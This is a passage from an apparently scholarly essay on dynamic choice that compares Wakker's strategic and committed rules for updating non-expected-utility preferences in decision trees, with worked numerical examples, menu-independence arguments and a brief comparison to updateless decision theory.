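Suppose she learns before the toss that after heads she will be able to exchange X for $45. A resolute agent would plan to make the exchange and to take B after tails, since that strategy is worth 26.9 and XA only 26.0. The strategic price of $41.12 correctly predicts the exchange, but the committed price of $53.63 does not, because it is calculated on the assumption that she would still choose A. Someone using the committed rule can get the right answer by adding the $45 to the tree and finding the best plan again, which means replacing A with B. The committed values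 from the original tree therefore do not reliably predict what she would do with options she had known about in advance. This problem would not arise with an offer that surprised her after the toss, because by then she would already have planned to take A.

### Strategic value as an induced preference

Wakker also supports the strategic rule by comparing it with a familiar problem in economics. A consumer chooses amounts R and C of two goods to maximise V(R,C), but an observer can see only the amount of the first good. The consumer's favourite bundle is (X,A). Wakker thinks it more natural for the observer to value any other amount R at the maximum of V(R,C) over all C than at V(R,A), because a consumer with a different amount of the first good would probably want a different amount of the second. Economists call the resulting ranking of R an induced preference.

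Suppose a woman rents a flat in the city centre and doesn't own a car, and a researcher wants to know how much she would like a house in the suburbs. She would probably buy a car if she moved, so the researcher shouldn't assume that she would live there without one. The value of the house to her is its value with whatever transport she would choose to go with it. On the strategic view, Z is like the house and B is like the car. Wakker says that although the agent appears to choose among X, Y and Z after heads, she is really choosing among these options combined with A or B.

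The comparison explains the formula well, but its weakness is that the woman who moves to the suburbs can actually buy a car, while the agent can no longer choose B after heads. Anything she "chooses" at node 2 is only a supposition about what she would have done. A critic might accept the reasoning about flats and cars and still deny that the agent can adjust her choice in a branch that no longer exists. Wakker answers that this objection relies on consequentialist intuitions, which a resolute chooser has already given up.

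In *Induced Preferences, Dynamic Consistency and Dutch Books* (1997), Kelsey and Milne consider an agent who maximises expected utility over a large set of variables, some of which the theorist cannot observe. Her induced preferences over the remaining variables typically do not have the expected utility form. Even so, nobody can trap her with a Dutch book, a series of bets that she would accept one at a time but that together guarantee her a loss.

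An agent's hidden actions may also change the probabilities of outcomes. Kelsey and Milne (1999), in *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, showed that an agent who obeys all of Savage's axioms can then look to an outsider as if her probabilities were not additive. According to an earlier paper by Milne and Kelsey (1994), *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, the induced preferences can take the rank-dependent form when the probabilities are known.

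These results concern hidden actions that the agent really takes, so they can't settle whether a supposed choice at node 2 should count. But they do show that someone's visible preferences can follow an unfamiliar pattern even when her full preferences are orderly. So a difference in mathematical form between V_E and V is not by itself an objection to strategic updating.

### What the updated preferences inherit from V

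Wakker asked which properties of V carry over to V_E under strategic updating and answered in one sentence, without proofs. He expected aversion to mean-preserving spreads to carry over, and thought that betweenness, comonotonic independence and differentiability might not.

A mean-preserving spread makes a gamble riskier without changing its average payoff, for example by replacing a sure $50 with an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent is averse to such spreads if she never prefers the riskier gamble. Suppose V has this property and R' is a spread of R. Then for every C, the strategy R'C is a spread of RC, so V(R'C) is no higher than V(RC). The maximum of V(R'C) over C therefore can't be higher than the maximum of V(RC), so strategic updating preserves the property. Committed updating does too, by the same argument with C fixed at A.

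The agent in Wakker's tree was never averse to all risks. Her weighting function exaggerates small probabilities, and she prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a sure $5. The result is more useful for other kinds of non-expected utility, in which agents always dislike risk.

Under betweenness, the condition in Gul and Lantto's compromise, a mixture of two equally good gambles is exactly as good as either. If V satisfies betweenness, committed updating preserves it, because every option has the same companion, A. Strategic updating may not preserve it, because X goes best with A and Z goes best with B, but a gamble that yields either X or Z at random must have the same companion in both cases.

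The same thing happens with hidden effort. Sinander (2023), in *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard*, studies an agent whose pay depends on output and whose employer can't observe how hard she works. She values each contract assuming she'll choose the best effort for it. Suppose she can give a project either a 90% chance of success or a 90% chance of failure. One contract pays $100 for success and another pays $100 for failure. If she cares only about her average pay, and not about effort, each contract is worth $90 to her. But if a coin toss after the work is done decides which contract applies, her average pay is only $50 whatever she does.

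Sinander's quasiconvexity axiom captures this pattern. It says that if the agent is indifferent between two contracts, she never prefers a mixture of them to either one. Strategic updating also implies this when V satisfies betweenness. Suppose R and R' have the same strategic value. If the agent pairs a mixture of them with any C, the result is a mixture of RC and R'C, which by betweenness is worth no more than the better of the two. Neither RC nor R'C is worth more than the strategic value that R and R' share, so the mixture can be worse than R and R' but not better.

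Comonotonic independence weakens the independence axiom. Two gambles are comonotonic if they never rank two events in opposite orders, as they would if one paid more on rainy days and the other paid more on sunny days. Full independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of them is better. The comonotonic version requires this only when all three gambles rank the events the same way and the mixing is done event by event. It is the characteristic axiom of rank-dependent theories under uncertainty. If an agent's updated preferences no longer satisfy it, no ordinary rank-dependent formula can describe them, even if V itself was rank-dependent.

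Committed updating also loses comonotonic independence, even though it holds the counterfactual choice fixed. The ranks of the payoffs at node 1 still depend on whether they are above or below the $100 that A could have paid. An even chance of a small increase in the payoff at node 1 carries 47% of the weight of a certain increase if the payoff is below $100, and 69% if it is above. No single weighting function at node 1 could produce both figures. The loss of comonotonic independence is therefore a weak reason to prefer the committed rule.

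Differentiability means that very small changes in a gamble have an approximately linear effect on its value. Taking a maximum can create a kink where the best companion changes. Suppose that node 1 offers a sure sum. Its best companion is A if the sum is below about $29.44 and B if it is larger. At that point, the weight on the utility of the sum jumps from 0.278 to 0.579, so an extra dollar adds about twice as much value. A kink can also appear if the agent gradually moves probability from Z to X, because the best companion changes from B to A at some point.

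V has kinks of its own in this example. If the agent holds B fixed and raises the sum at node 1, the weight on that sum drops from 0.579 to 0.421 as it passes $40, because it overtakes B's payoff and becomes the best outcome in the strategy. Machina (2001), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences over Lotteries*, distinguished two types of kink and found that rank-dependent functions can't avoid the type he calls locally nonseparable, while Fréchet differentiable functions, which are smooth in a standard sense, can't have it. Strategic updating therefore adds kinks to a rank-dependent V that already had some, which is a smaller loss than introducing them to a smooth V.

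## Menu independence against agreement with the prior ranking

Wakker defends the strategic ranking of Z above Y with the method by which economists find out what consumers want.

### Taking X off the menu

Suppose a consumer can have X, Y or Z and is willing to choose only X. An economist who watches her can infer that she prefers X to Y and to Z, but not how she compares Y with Z. To find out, he takes X away and offers her Y and Z, if only as a thought experiment. If she is now willing to choose only Z, he concludes that she prefers Z to Y. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

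He saw her choose Z over Y from a menu without X, and he infers that she also prefers Z to Y when X is available. This inference requires menu independence, which means that the ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Wakker states it as a requirement that the value of Z should not depend on X. Ordinary consumer theory makes the same assumption when it assigns each bundle of goods its own value and has the consumer pick the most valuable bundle she can afford.

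To apply the method to node 1, the economist removes X before the toss and leaves everything else unchanged, including both options at node 2. Of the four remaining strategies, ZB is worth 25.7, YA 24.2, and YB and ZA 23.9 each. A resolute agent therefore plans ZB and takes Z after heads, which reveals that she prefers Z to Y. By menu independence, she also prefers Z to Y when X is available. She must know from the start that X is missing, because if she found out later, she would already have planned A.

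The method works for any two options R and R' at node 1. If the menu contains only these two, a resolute agent compares the best plan that includes R with the best plan that includes R', and takes the option from the better plan. She therefore takes R if the maximum of V(RC) over C is greater than the maximum of V(R'C) over C. An economist who offered her the options two at a time would recover the whole strategic ranking.

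### How the committed ranking reverses

With all three options available at node 1, a committed updater holds A fixed and ranks Y above Z. Based on this ranking, we would expect her to choose Y from a menu without X. But if she applies the committed rule to that smaller menu, her best plan is ZB, so she holds B fixed instead. Z is then worth 25.7 and Y 23.9, so her ranking reverses even though Y and Z are the same gambles.

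Wakker points out that replacing X with something similar to Z would have the same effect as removing it. For example, if the third option were $41 for sure, the best plan would combine it with B, for a value of 25.9. Even taking $2 off X's top prize has this effect.

| Third option beside Y and Z | Best plan | Committed values of Y and Z | Strategic values of Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $112 or nothing | Third option with A | 24.2 and 23.9 | 24.2 and 25.7 |
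| Even chance of $110 or nothing | Z with B | 23.9 and 25.7 | 24.2 and 25.7 |
| $41 for sure | Third option with B | 23.9 and 25.7 | 24.2 and 25.7 |
| None | Z with B | 23.9 and 25.7 | 24.2 and 25.7 |

The change is also sudden, with the committed value of Z jumping from 23.9 to 25.7 as X's top prize falls past about $110.16. It is hard to see why a difference of a few cents in X's prize should make Z so much more attractive than Y when the agent is not comparing X with either of them.

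Wakker also objects to the order in which the agent must work. To find the committed value of Z, she must first inspect the whole menu at node 1 and identify the best plan. By then she knows that she will take X, so the committed values come too late to guide her choice. To find the strategic value of Z, she needs to know only Z and the options at node 2.

### Which other things must stay equal

A defender of committed updating can reject the experiment. Both sides agree that removing X reveals something about Y and Z only if everything else relevant stays the same. Wakker thinks this means keeping the menu at node 2 the same, while his opponent thinks it means keeping the agent's choice there the same. On the opponent's view, the economist should therefore remove B as well as X. With only A left at node 2, the agent takes Y, because YA is worth 24.2 and ZA 23.9.

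Wakker replies that this smaller tree rests on contradictory assumptions. X is not available at node 1, yet the only reason to restrict node 2 to A is that X is available. This is a good reply if the smaller tree is meant to show what a resolute agent would do if she had never been offered X, since she would then have planned B. But the defender may instead be asking whether the agent would rather have Y or Z, supposing that she would have taken A. That question is not contradictory, and the answer is Y. However, this answer no longer predicts what she would choose from a menu of Y and Z.

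### Where strategic updating departs from the prior ranking

The defender can also object to strategic updating. Before the toss, the agent ranked YA above ZA and planned to take A after tails. Yet once the coin lands heads, strategic updating ranks Z above Y, because it compares YA with ZB, two plans that differ in both branches.

Strategic updating therefore fails agreement with the prior ranking. This condition requires the agent to rank options at a node in the same order as V ranks the strategies that contain them, with the counterfactual choice held fixed. It is stronger than dynamic consistency, which both rules preserve.

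To apply the condition, we must specify which counterfactual choice at node 2 is held fixed. No ranking could agree with V for every such choice, because V ranks Y above Z when the choice is A, but Z above Y when it is B. The planned choice is the natural candidate, but the plan depends on the menu at node 1, so a ranking that satisfies the condition can also change with that menu.

Wakker wrote that under resolute choice the updated values should be "in complete agreement with prior preference". Strategic updating agrees with V in one respect: it ranks R above R' exactly when the best plan containing R is better than the best plan containing R'. A defender of committed updating would instead compare plans that share A. The two comparisons give the same ranking for an expected utility maximiser, so she never has to choose between them.

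### Why no ranking can satisfy both demands

The conflict follows from the definitions. Suppose that A and B are always available at node 2, and consider four conditions:

- Resolute choice: whatever the menu at node 1, the agent takes an option that belongs to a best available plan.
- Revealed preference: if she is willing to take only R from a menu of R and R', she ranks R above R' on that menu.
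- Menu independence: if she ranks R above R' on one menu at node 1, she does so on every menu there that contains both.
- Agreement with the prior ranking: if XA is the only best plan, she ranks R above R' exactly when V(RA) > V(R'A).

When the menu is Y and Z, the only best plan is ZB, so she takes Z by resolute choice. Revealed preference then implies that she ranks Z above Y on that menu, and menu independence implies that she also ranks Z above Y when X is available. But when X is available, XA is the only best plan and V(YA) > V(ZA), so agreement with the prior ranking requires her to rank Y above Z. No ranking can do both, which completes the proof.

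The same reasoning applies to any two options R and R' with different strategic values. If R has the higher value, every best plan for the menu of R and R' contains R, so the agent takes R and ranks it above R' on every menu. Resolute choice, revealed preference and menu independence therefore require her to rank such options as strategic updating does. Adding agreement with the prior ranking produces a contradiction in any tree where the committed rule ranks two of these options in the opposite order.

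The proof uses only three facts about V, not the rank-dependent formula. XA is the best plan overall, ZB is the best plan without X, and YA is better than ZA. An expected utility maximiser can't rank plans this way, because her preferences are separable across events.

### Is menu independence a reasonable demand?

Sensible people violate menu independence in some well-known cases. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, repeat Amartya Sen's explanation that the diner learns something about the quality of the other dishes from seeing frog's legs on the menu. They also mention Sen's guest at a college tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of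 cake, perhaps to avoid seeming greedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences adds the case of Erna, who politely leaves the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were also an orange.

The term "menu independence" also comes from Sen. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) argued that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. Wakker accepts that menu independence is unreasonable in some classic examples. But he thinks that in such cases preference has no clear meaning and standard optimisation is impossible, so he assumes menu independence, as normative theories traditionally do. This explains why a theorist would want the assumption, but it doesn't show that the agent at node 1 has to satisfy it.

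Is she like the diner or Erna? Removing X tells her nothing new about Y or Z, since she already knows their prizes and probabilities, and nobody will think her greedy. But it does change what she would have done after tails, which matters to her because her preferences aren't separable across events. A defender of committed updating could say that $40 with A planned and $40 with B planned are different options, just as the last apple differs from an apple beside an orange.

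Redescribing the options in this way is a standard response to Sen's examples. As Kalai and colleagues note, the tea party guest looks consistent again once the description of each slice includes how greedy he would seem for taking it. But fine enough descriptions can make any choice look consistent. According to *What We Choose, What We Prefer*, a good account of the objects of choice should keep the usual consistency conditions plausible while leaving it possible to violate them. Including the plan for node 2 in the descriptions passes this test, since an agent could still rank YA above ZA on one menu and below it on another. But it turns Y and Z into whole strategies, which V had already ranked before the toss. The committed rule then no longer violates menu independence, but whether the agent prefers Y to Z is no longer a separate question.

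Another response is that consistency conditions apply only when a change of menu leaves the agent's information about the desirability of the options unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, it isn't clear how far anyone can identify such changes without relying on conditions of the same type. Removing X illustrates this difficulty. It gives the agent no new information about the gambles but leads her to revise her plan, and the two sides disagree about whether a revised plan makes Z more desirable.

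Sen's examples also differ from this one in the choices an observer would see. Kalai and colleagues ask how many orderings a theorist needs to explain someone's choices from every possible menu. The diner needs two, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The agent at node 1 needs only one, as long as node 2 stays the same, because she takes X whenever it is available and otherwise prefers Z to Y. Someone who follows the committed rule makes the same choices. So only the diner's choices force a theorist to accept that the menu matters. For the agent, only the committed ranking of the options she leaves behind changes, and the option ranked second may not be the one she would have taken if the first had never been on offer.

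### Rational choice without menu independence

Perhaps rationality doesn't require menu independence. The essay *Rational choice* proposes a means-ends test, under which a person's choices are rational if every sequence of decisions leads her only to outcomes she would have accepted if she had chosen directly from all the possible outcomes at the start. A party guest fails this test if she wants exactly one glass of wine in total but always takes the larger amount when choosing between two, because if she accepts the first glass, she goes on to drink a second. But a person can pass the test even if she chooses apples from a menu of apples, bananas and cherries and refuses apples when only apples and bananas are offered.

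A resolute agent does well by this standard because she ends up with the plan she would have chosen at the start. So pointing out that her committed ranking shifts could not persuade her to change her choices.

But the same essay defines preference in a way that helps Wakker. A person prefers one thing to another, on this definition, if she is disposed to take it when the other is the only alternative. If A and B stay available at node 2, a resolute agent therefore prefers Z to Y by definition, whether or not X is also on the menu, and Wakker no longer needs menu independence as a separate premise. To resist his conclusion, a defender of committed updating has to deny that preferences are dispositions to choose from pairs, which is a larger commitment than accepting Sen's cake example.

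### Strategic updating depends on the other menu

Strategic values don't depend on the other options at node 1, but they do depend on what was available at node 2, as Wakker acknowledges. Removing options there gives three different rankings of X, Y and Z:

| Options at node 2 | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 26.0 | 24.2 | 25.7 | X, Z, Y |
| A only | 26.0 | 24.2 | 23.9 | X, Y, Z |
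| B only | 25.6 | 23.9 | 25.7 | Z, X, Y |

Under strategic updating, removing B makes Y better than Z, even though B was not part of the best plan and the agent could not have taken it after heads. Under committed updating, if X is available, removing B or any other option except X or A leaves XA as the best plan, so the committed values of the remaining options stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar condition for choices, called property α, under which removing options that a person doesn't choose doesn't change what she chooses. Committed updating extends this stability to the ranking of the options she rejects, while strategic updating does not.

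But a resolute agent's choices also depend on B. Suppose node 1 offers only Y and Z. She takes Z if B is available at node 2, and Y if it isn't. Any ranking that predicts her choices from pairs therefore has to change when B disappears. Nothing she does requires the ranking of Y and Z to change when X disappears, so the strategic rule's sensitivity to B is easier to defend than the committed rule's sensitivity to X. The strategic rule's sensitivity is also more gradual. If B's sure payment fell from $40, the strategic value of Z would fall continuously with it, dropping below that of Y at about $35.49.

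This dependence also limits the revealed-preference argument. Wakker says that it doesn't matter whether the economist knows about node 2, because the economist can observe the choice between Y and Z either way. That is true of a single observation. But if B were only sometimes available, the economist would see her take Z on one occasion and Y on another from what looked like the same menu, and might conclude that she was inconsistent. His observations at node 1 are reliable only while node 2 stays the same.

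### What counts as a preference at a node

Jaffray, who doubts that preference at such a node is well defined, notes that an observer can see only the decisions on the realised path, not a whole strategy. Revealed preference in a tree therefore always relies on some hypothetical choices. If more decisions follow a node, he suggests first letting the agent choose her whole continuation at once. This is not enough if her choice depends on what she would do at nodes elsewhere, so he concludes that the theorist has to use a hypothetical tree in which that node is the only decision node.

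Removing X doesn't produce such a tree, because the agent still has a decision at node 2. When she takes Z, she is carrying out ZB, so her choice reflects both what she thinks of Z and how well Z goes with B. The trees that would qualify give different rankings: X, Z, Y with node 1 in isolation; X, Y, Z with A fixed at node 2; and Z, X, Y with B fixed there. Jaffray admits that the choice of hypothetical tree "remains somewhat arbitrary".

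His own practice of judging each node in isolation gives the agent a stable ranking, but it weakens the connection between preference and choice in the original tree, where she may act against that ranking to follow a plan. Wakker keeps that connection, but must therefore accept that her ranking at node 1 depends on the menu at node 2.

If Jaffray is right, the question of whether she prefers Y to Z has no definite answer until someone specifies the hypothetical tree. Committed updating gives her preference in a tree where A is the only option at node 2, and strategic updating gives her preference in a tree where X is gone but A and B remain. Under some update rules for agents who have no single probability distribution, preferences after an event explicitly depend on the choice problem in which the agent formed her plan.

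## What each rule supposes about choices never made

After heads, an agent who uses strategic updating compares X with Z by giving X its value beside A, 26.0, and Z its value beside B, 25.7. She therefore values X as if she would have chosen A after tails, and Z as if she would have chosen B. At most one of these assumptions can be true. An agent who uses committed updating assumes A throughout, so her assumptions never conflict. But she planned A because she was going to take X. She still assumes A when she values Z, even though, given her preferences, she would not have planned A if she had been going to take Z.

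The strategic value of Z fits an agent who had planned to take Z. Her best plan would have been ZB, so she would have taken B after tails. The committed value fits an agent who planned XA and switches to Z only after seeing heads, because she would still have taken A after tails.

The difference matters if she is tempted to depart from her plan. Judged by strategic values, she would lose little by switching from X to Z, because before the toss XA is worth only 47 cents more in hand than ZB. But if she would have taken A after tails, switching leaves her with ZA, which is worth only about $36.80. By her original ranking, the switch costs her about $3.70. The strategic value of Z is the value of ZB, a plan she could have made but did not, so it is a poor guide to what she loses by abandoning XA.

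Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, also hold the other branch fixed. Under their rules, an agent's preferences after an event depend on the plan she chose and the plans she could have chosen. They test whether she is dynamically consistent by comparing her plan only with available plans that lead to the same outcomes if the event does not happen. Their example is someone who divides a fixed budget among bets on several events. Once one event has happened, she would have won more by staking everything on it, but it would be absurd to call her original bets inconsistent for that reason.

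This example justifies the restriction for a rule that looks only at payoffs within the event. It justifies it less well for strategic updating, which ranks whole plans by their value before the event. Strategic updating would still lower the value of a plan that stakes everything on one event, because that plan wins nothing if the event does not happen.

### When X turns out to be missing

Wakker describes a case in which the committed assumption is plainly right. The agent expects X to be available after heads, so she plans XA. The coin lands heads, and she finds out that X is missing only when she reaches node 1. If the coin had landed tails, she would have taken A without learning this. Her choice is therefore between completing YA, worth 24.2, and ZA, worth 23.9, so she should take Y.

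If she applied strategic updating to the tree she had believed in, she would value Z at 25.7 and Y at 24.2, and take Z. Those values would suit an agent who knew before the toss that X was missing, since she could have planned B. But this agent did not know that, and Wakker agrees that it is reasonable for her to hold A fixed.

He denies, however, that her preference for Y reflects her attitude to risk. It comes from her false belief, and a different false belief could have produced a different preference. Suppose she had wrongly expected to find $41 for sure at node 1 in place of X. She would then have planned B for tails. When she found that the $41 was missing, she would compare YB, worth 23.9, with ZB, worth 25.7, and take Z. Her attitude to risk, Y and Z are the same in both cases, and only her false belief differs.

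This is a good reason not to use her choice after a surprise to measure how she feels about Y and Z in general. But she still has to choose between them, and it doesn't help her do that. She uses her attitude to risk, in the form of V, to compare YA with ZA. An economist who wants a stable measure of her preferences and an agent who has just found X missing may reasonably want different rankings.

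### Allowing for the surprise in advance

A strategic updater can reach the right answer if the tree includes the chance of a surprise. Suppose the agent knows before the toss that, if the coin lands heads, there is a 10% chance that X will be missing. She will find out whether it is missing only after the coin lands heads. Her preferences are the same as before.

She now has three decision nodes to plan for: heads with X available, heads with X missing, and tails. The first offers three options and the others two each, so there are twelve strategies. One of them is to take X if it is available, Y if X is missing, and A after tails. This gives her $112 with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. She gets $100 with probability 0.025 from Y and 0.25 from A, or 0.275 in total, and nothing with probability one half. Since w(0.225) is 0.2761 and w(0.5) is 0.4206, the strategy is worth

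0.2761 × 63.58 + (0.4206 − 0.2761) × 57.54 ≈ 25.87

The five best strategies are:

| Heads, X available | Heads, X missing | Tails | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | A | 25.87 |
| X | Z | A | 25.80 |
| Z | Z | B | 25.69 |
| X | Z | B | 25.55 |
| X | Y | B | 25.53 |

At the node where X is missing, Y has a strategic value of 25.87 and Z has a value of 25.80, so the agent takes Y. If she planned to take Z there instead, her best choice after tails would now be A, where before it was B, because she would still take X nine times out of ten after heads and so would still have a reason to choose A.

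Committed updating gives the same answer, as it must at a node with only two options. The disagreement over the surprise therefore disappears once the agent can plan for it. The disagreement arose because the original tree did not include the situation she ended up in.

With these preferences, her best plan is still to take Y when X is missing, as long as the chance that X is missing is below about 29%. Above that, she does best to take $40 everywhere, even when X is available, and both rules then rank Z above Y at the node where X is missing. At 100%, she is in the same position as someone who hears before the toss that X is gone. The same set of preferences therefore leads her to respond differently to a real surprise and to an announced removal.

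An agent who thought of the surprise as possible but very unlikely would also have planned Y. This supports taking Y even if she never thought of the surprise, though in that case she can't be carrying out a plan. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the contingencies the agent envisages, which may differ from those in a theorist's tree.

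His example is an investor in a drug company that is running trials of its only product. The investor may think that the company could report that the product performed badly, report that it did not, or report nothing, while a theorist might assume that only the first two are possible. If so, her choice today has to prepare her for hearing nothing as well as for hearing that the product did not perform badly.

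By this standard, the agent who never imagined that X could be missing is not dynamically inconsistent, whichever option she takes, because she made no plan for that situation. The case for Y has to rest on what she would have done after tails.

### Second thoughts

Wakker also considers an agent who still has every option available but reconsiders her plan. She planned XA, the coin landed heads, and she is now deciding again whether to take X. She assumes that after tails she would have taken A without reconsidering. She therefore ranks X above Y and Y above Z, as committed updating requires.

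Wakker replies that she can't question X and still treat A as settled, because the reason for A was that she would take X after heads. He thinks that if it makes sense for her to reconsider at all, she should also suppose that she would have reconsidered after tails, in which case ZB deserves more attention than YA. He also doubts whether a theory of rational choice should rest on agents who make plans and then change their minds.

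Whether this reply succeeds depends on why she has second thoughts. If she has a general doubt about her plan, she would have had the same doubt after tails. She must therefore reconsider both choices together, comparing the original six strategies again, and XA still ranks highest. But she may instead have learned on arriving at node 1 that X is less reliable than she had thought. She would not have learned this after tails, and would have taken A as planned. This is a milder form of the surprise case, so she should hold A fixed.

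Reconsidering both choices together has a practical advantage if the original plan was a mistake. Suppose she carelessly planned ZB, which she can improve only by changing both choices. After heads, though, it is too late to change what she would have done after tails. Taking X is an improvement only if she would also have switched to A after tails. Otherwise she ends up with XB, which is slightly worse than ZB.

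### Commitments from outside the tree

She may also have a reason to take A that has nothing to do with X, such as a promise to a friend that she will take A if the coin lands tails. In that case she would have taken A after tails whatever she does after heads, so Wakker accepts that she should rank the options in the committed order: X, then Y, then Z.

As with the surprise, he denies that this ranking reflects her attitude to risk. If she had promised to take B, she would rank Z first, then X, then Y. He thinks a theorist could produce any ranking by choosing the right commitment. He says the same of a mother who announces in advance how she will follow a coin toss. Strotz, Hammond and others had recommended putting such commitments into the tree, and Wakker repeats their advice. Here that means removing B from node 2, which leaves A as the only companion available, and the two rules then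 agree about every option.

A defender of committed updating might ask why a promise to a friend should count when a resolution does not, since a resolute agent has committed herself to A by making a plan. If she can keep a promise that no longer suits her, she can presumably keep a resolution too.

Wakker's best answer is that the resolution, unlike the promise, depended on X. She resolved to take A because it went well with X, so without X she has no reason to take A. But this answer works only if she could have known in time that she would not take X. If she finds out only after the coin lands heads, she would have kept her resolution after tails just as surely as her promise.

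### When several plans tie for best

Strategic updating has a different problem when more than one plan is best. In another of Wakker's examples, a fair coin leads to one of two nodes, and both offer the same three options. Two of the options, X and Y, are now any prizes the agent finds equally good, such as a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. The third, M, is a fair coin toss between X and Y.

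She likes to let chance decide, and she likes it best when both prizes are equally likely. Wakker specifies only how she ranks the plans, but a simple formula gives the same ranking. If p is her overall chance of getting X, counted before the first toss, let

V = p(1 − p)

V is zero if she is certain which prize she will get and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. For each of the nine strategies, p is the average of the chances of X at the two nodes. For example, if she plans X at node 1 and M at node 2, p is three quarters and V is 0.1875.

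| | X at node 2 | M at node 2 | Y at node 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X at node 1** | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| **M at node 1** | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| **Y at node 1** | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Three plans tie for best: XY, YX and MM. If the agent uses committed updating, her ranking at node 1 depends on which of them she had in mind:

- If she planned XY, she holds Y fixed and prefers X to M and M to Y.
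- If she planned YX, she holds X fixed and prefers Y to M and M to X.
- If she planned MM, she holds M fixed, prefers M to either prize and is indifferent between X and Y.

Wakker regards all three rankings as equally plausible, so we cannot work out what the agent prefers at node 1 from the tree and her original preferences alone. A defender of committed updating can reply that the agent also knows which plan she chose. The rules that Hanany and Klibanoff propose explicitly make her later preferences depend partly on that plan.

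Hanany and Klibanoff also consider a requirement for ties, but have no strong opinion on whether to impose it. If another plan was as good as the chosen one at the start and has the same outcomes if the event does not happen, the agent must remain indifferent between the two after the event. This requirement would not rule out the three rankings here, because no two of the tied plans make the same choice at node 2.

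Strategic updating gives only one ranking. X is worth 0.25 beside Y, Y is worth 0.25 beside X, and M is worth 0.25 beside M, so the agent is indifferent among all three options. The same is true at node 2. Suppose she always breaks ties by taking the first option listed, which is X at both nodes. She then chooses an option with the highest strategic value at each node, but she is certain to get X, and V is zero. Her plan is one of the two with the lowest value in the table.

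This is consistent with Wakker's theorem, which implies that an option has the highest strategic value at a node if it belongs to some best plan. X belongs to a best plan at both nodes, but that plan is XY at node 1 and YX at node 2. When several plans are best, the agent can combine parts of different plans, so the choices at different nodes have to come from the same best plan only when there is just one.

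She could avoid the problem here by settling ties at random, since a random choice between X and Y is the same as M. This would not help in other trees. In the original tree, for example, XA and ZB tie at 25.7 if X pays about $110.16 instead of $112. Strategic updating then makes her indifferent between X and Z at node 1 and between A and B at node 2. If she tosses a coin at whichever node she reaches, her strategy is worth only 24.9.

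Keeping to one complete strategy, as resolute choice requires, would prevent this. Jaffray makes this explicit in his veto process by labelling every strategy on the list and marking each decision in the tree with the labels of the strategies it belongs to. The agent chooses one labelled strategy at the start and can follow its label at later nodes. She can't work out from strategic values alone which of the tied plans she chose. She has to remember it, and a committed updater uses the same fact to value her options.

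Wei Dai's updateless decision theory uses a similar remedy. The theory describes an algorithm that must decide what output to return for each input it might receive. If the algorithm selects each output separately, it can fail when two copies of it need to give different answers. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) sets out the revised version, UDT1.1. Before considering the input it has received, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It then selects a best mapping and returns the output that mapping assigns to that input. If it stores the mapping, it need not calculate expected utility again.

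Dai's algorithm maximises expected utility and the agent in Wakker's example does not, but both can avoid mismatched choices by choosing once between whole plans. In making that choice, the agent can break the tie between XY, YX and MM however she likes.

### Are these only vacuous promises?

Suppose the agent chose XY and the coin takes her to node 1. She takes X and is certain to get it. Yet both rules allow her to value X as an even chance of X or Y, because she planned to take Y at node 2. Wakker expects some readers to find this unsatisfactory, since they may feel that she is relying on a "vacuous promise" about what she would have done in a situation she knows did not occur. A consequentialist would ignore node 2 and rank M above both X and Y, so she would want another coin toss.

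Wakker again answers that such intuitions are consequentialist, so the complaint is an objection to resolute choice. He applies the same reasoning to his own proposal, strategic updating. He asks readers who find it undesirable to question resolute choice, and he accepts that they may treat his paper as a negative result about resolute choice.

This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that unrealised choices should never matter. But a critic can accept resolute choice and still object that strategic updating needs more than one promise. After choosing XY, a committed updater makes one promise, to take Y at node 2, and uses it to value all three options at node 1. A strategic updater uses a different promise for each option at node 1: Y at node 2 if she takes X, X if she takes Y, and M if she takes M. She could keep all three only if her choice at node 2 depended on her choice at node 1.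 Because the nodes are on separate branches, her choices can be connected only by the single plan she made before the toss.

Wakker can avoid this objection by treating strategic values as comparisons between plans that were open to the agent before the toss. On this reading, "Y is as good as X at node 1" means only that some best plan includes Y and some best plan includes X. That is true and requires no promises. But it doesn't follow that an agent who chose XY may now take Y. If she would have taken Y at node 2 as well, switching gives her YY, which is worth zero.

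An observer can check the promises to some extent. If she goes through the same tree many times and the observer sees her take X at both nodes, she was not following XY, even if she gave XY as her reason for taking X at node 1.

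## Nodes reached by the agent's own earlier choice

In Wakker's tree, whether the agent reaches node 1 depends only on the coin. In most real problems, it also depends on her own earlier choices. The firm in Sarin and Wakker's example has to decide how to market its product when costs are high only because it chose to make the product. When it learns that costs are high, it can look back on that choice and on the marketing decision it would have faced if costs had been low.

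The production decision is what Wakker calls a past decision, because the firm had to make it a particular way to reach its present node. The low-cost marketing decision is counterfactual, because it lies beyond a chance move that went the other way. Other authors often called counterfactual decisions "forgone", but Wakker avoided the word to prevent confusion with past decisions.

Under Wakker's updating rule, the agent holds each past decision fixed at the choice that brought her to the node, and drops every strategy that would have led her away from it. This removes any decisions she would have faced after choosing differently, but decisions on branches that chance has ruled out stay open. He considers it logically necessary to fix past decisions, since the agent could not otherwise be where she is, but says that what she would have done at a counterfactual node is "up to one's imagination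 and plans".

### A sure $45 before the toss

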